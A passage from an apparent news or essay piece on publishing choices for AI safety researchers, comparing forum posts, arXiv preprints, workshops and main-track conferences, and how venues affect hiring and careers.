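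Much of the disagreement depends on who would read the post. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference starts, so peer review may add few readers for a well-known researcher. A post by a newcomer with no followers and no doctorate may get little attention, and an employer who has never heard of them will find it hard to judge. The case against papers is therefore weakest for newcomers, who have the most to gain from a first publication.

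### Posting to arXiv

An arXiv preprint seems like a sensible compromise between a forum post and a peer-reviewed paper. It doesn't need peer review, but it appears in Google Scholar, and other researchers can cite it without having to defend citing a forum. People who write evidence summaries for governments and companies often search only indexed publications, so they may never see research that exists only as a forum post.

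The objection is that forum posts are rarely ready to upload to arXiv. Someone with a finished paper can submit it in 15 minutes, but one author who kept a record spent 89 hours turning a post into an arXiv paper. The original post had taken perhaps 20 hours to write. A second contributor, who spent another 20 to 60 hours on the conversion, thought the added text, citations and figures improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the struggle with page layout did not. arXiv's volunteer moderators can also reject submissions. They turned down one interpretability researcher's post because it was a blog post, and later rejected a properly typeset version without explaining why.

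arXiv has since become harder to use in two ways that matter for safety researchers. Its computer science section now requires review articles and position papers to come with proof of successful peer review. 404 Media reports that arXiv called this stronger enforcement of existing rules, a response to a flood of papers that AI had made quick to write. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, as The Decoder notes. A paper that measures how often a model deceives its users can still go up at once, but a conceptual argument about why models might deceive people may have to be accepted somewhere first. Since arXiv wants acceptance by a journal or conference, a workshop probably isn't enough. This gives authors of conceptual work a stronger reason to submit to AIES or a position-paper track than they had when the arXiv debate began.

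The second change affects beginners. Until January 2026, someone with an email address at a reputable university or research institution could post to arXiv for the first time without further checks. First-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). A MATS fellow can ask their mentor, but someone working alone may not know a suitable endorser and could meet one at a workshop.

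### The safety field's own institutions

Ford argues that the safety community has built a parallel system for producing knowledge. A young researcher can train at a programme such as MATS, get a grant from a donor worried about AI, join a nonprofit and publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, without ever needing a university's approval. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

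Expecting rapid AI progress soon makes this system more attractive. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel they can't be "standing around writing". For that person, one rejection from NeurIPS can use up half of those two years, and a tenure decision six years away hardly matters if they think the world will be unrecognisable by then.

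Ford worries that ideas in this system don't get enough scrutiny and that outsiders have little reason to trust the results. Several readers replied in Transformer's comments that this picture was out of date. One pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had worked hard to involve traditional academics, with a conference and a £15 million grant round that could fund only half the projects the institute wanted to support. Another wrote that training programmes now recruit well beyond the original community, including by advertising on LinkedIn, and doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. But a commenter who runs a safety programme thought the field does put too much emphasis on fast progress and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

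The main-track counts partly support the critics, since a field that published 999 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 isn't cut off from academia. But most of those papers showed no link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so the count is weak evidence about the people Ford was describing. Academic safety research can grow quickly while a smaller group keeps publishing mainly for its own members.

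### Jobs outside universities

A tenure committee's opinion shouldn't affect where researchers publish if they never plan to apply for a faculty job. Other employers may still care about venues, but the evidence on this is mixed.

Some hiring depends heavily on personal contacts. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider people Altair already knew than strangers from the internet. Meeting a member of a team like this at a workshop could help an applicant more than presenting a paper there. But strangers still need to give the team something to judge, and a peer-reviewed paper is an obvious choice.

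Large companies seem to reward main-track papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that an ICLR acceptance raised authors' chances of working at one of six big technology firms. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among the six and may differ, but the result suggests that venues still matter for researchers who leave academia.

Once researchers are hired, their employer may influence what they publish more than the venue does. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The employee said this process affected which projects people were willing to start. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that a company researcher's short publication record may reflect the company's caution.

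The training programmes MATS, LASR Labs and Apart Research all advertise the papers that their participants publish, which is indirect evidence that applicants and donors value publications. It doesn't show how a fellowship, a safety institute or a funder would choose between an applicant with one main-track paper and another with four workshop papers. Applicants need the selection criteria for the particular job or grant to know that.

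A researcher who joins a nonprofit at 25 may want a university post at 32, and a hiring committee will then judge the papers from those seven years by academic standards. Someone who thinks such a move is at all likely has a reason to send at least their best work to a conference's main track.

### First choice or fallback

A workshop paper may never have been meant for a main track, or a main track may have just rejected it. Both kinds look the same on a CV, and the conference calendar encourages cases in between.

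Authors who submitted to the NeurIPS main track in 2026 saw their reviews on July 22, and their discussion with reviewers ended on August 3. NeurIPS suggested that workshops take papers until August 29. It announced main-track decisions on September 24, and workshops had until September 29 to announce theirs. Authors with mediocre scores therefore had time to send a version of their paper to a workshop in case the main track rejected it. If the main track accepted the paper, they were supposed to keep it out of the workshop, although the workshop's reviewers had probably already read it.

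If everyone follows the rules, none of the papers at a NeurIPS workshop were accepted by that year's main track, so an evaluator can infer that each one was rejected or never submitted. Many of the rejected papers will still be good.

ICML's suggested workshop deadline, April 24, was six days before main-track decisions, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted papers until May 8, which gave rejected authors eight days to submit there. The workshop's deadline was also two days after the NeurIPS deadline, and it welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, so an author could send a full paper to NeurIPS on Wednesday and a version of it to the workshop on Friday. That author would be using the workshop to reach an extra audience in July, while NeurIPS was still reviewing the paper, rather than as a fallback or an alternative to the main track.

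With authors' permission, NeurIPS could match workshop papers on OpenReview with earlier main-track submissions and count how many had been rejected, how many were still under review and how many had never been submitted. Without that count, a hiring committee has no good basis for assuming that a workshop paper was rejected from a conference, but it can ask the candidate.

### How three researchers might choose

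A master's student who finishes an interpretability project in August 2026 and plans to apply to doctoral programmes should probably submit the work to both a NeurIPS workshop and ICLR. Many programmes have December deadlines. The workshop's decision comes by September 29, in time for every application, while ICLR's comes on December 9, which may be too late for some. The rules allow submitting to both, and the extra work is small. The student shouldn't expect to get a recommendation letter through the workshop that year, because it doesn't meet until December 11 at the earliest.

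A workshop acceptance is less useful to an assistant professor in a machine learning department. If the department expects two or three high-quality conference papers a year, as UC San Diego's data science institute does, the professor has good reason to submit each finished project to a conference's main track, and to try another conference if it is rejected. The professor might still encourage students to present early versions at workshops, since the students need the practice and contacts more than the professor needs another publication. An assistant professor in a policy school could reasonably present a paper at AIES, publish only the abstract in the proceedings, and then submit the full paper to a law review.

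A nonprofit researcher who discovers that a widely used safety test is easy to cheat needs to quickly reach the few dozen people who run it, and a clear post or preprint can do that the same day. By the time NeurIPS decides whether to accept the paper, companies may have relied on the test to release several more models. Academic publication can wait, but it may still be worth pursuing. By their own estimate, someone who sees a 30% chance of very advanced AI within two years has a 70% chance of still needing a career after that. If a co-author is about to apply for faculty jobs, it may make sense to post the result now and let the co-author lead the conference version.
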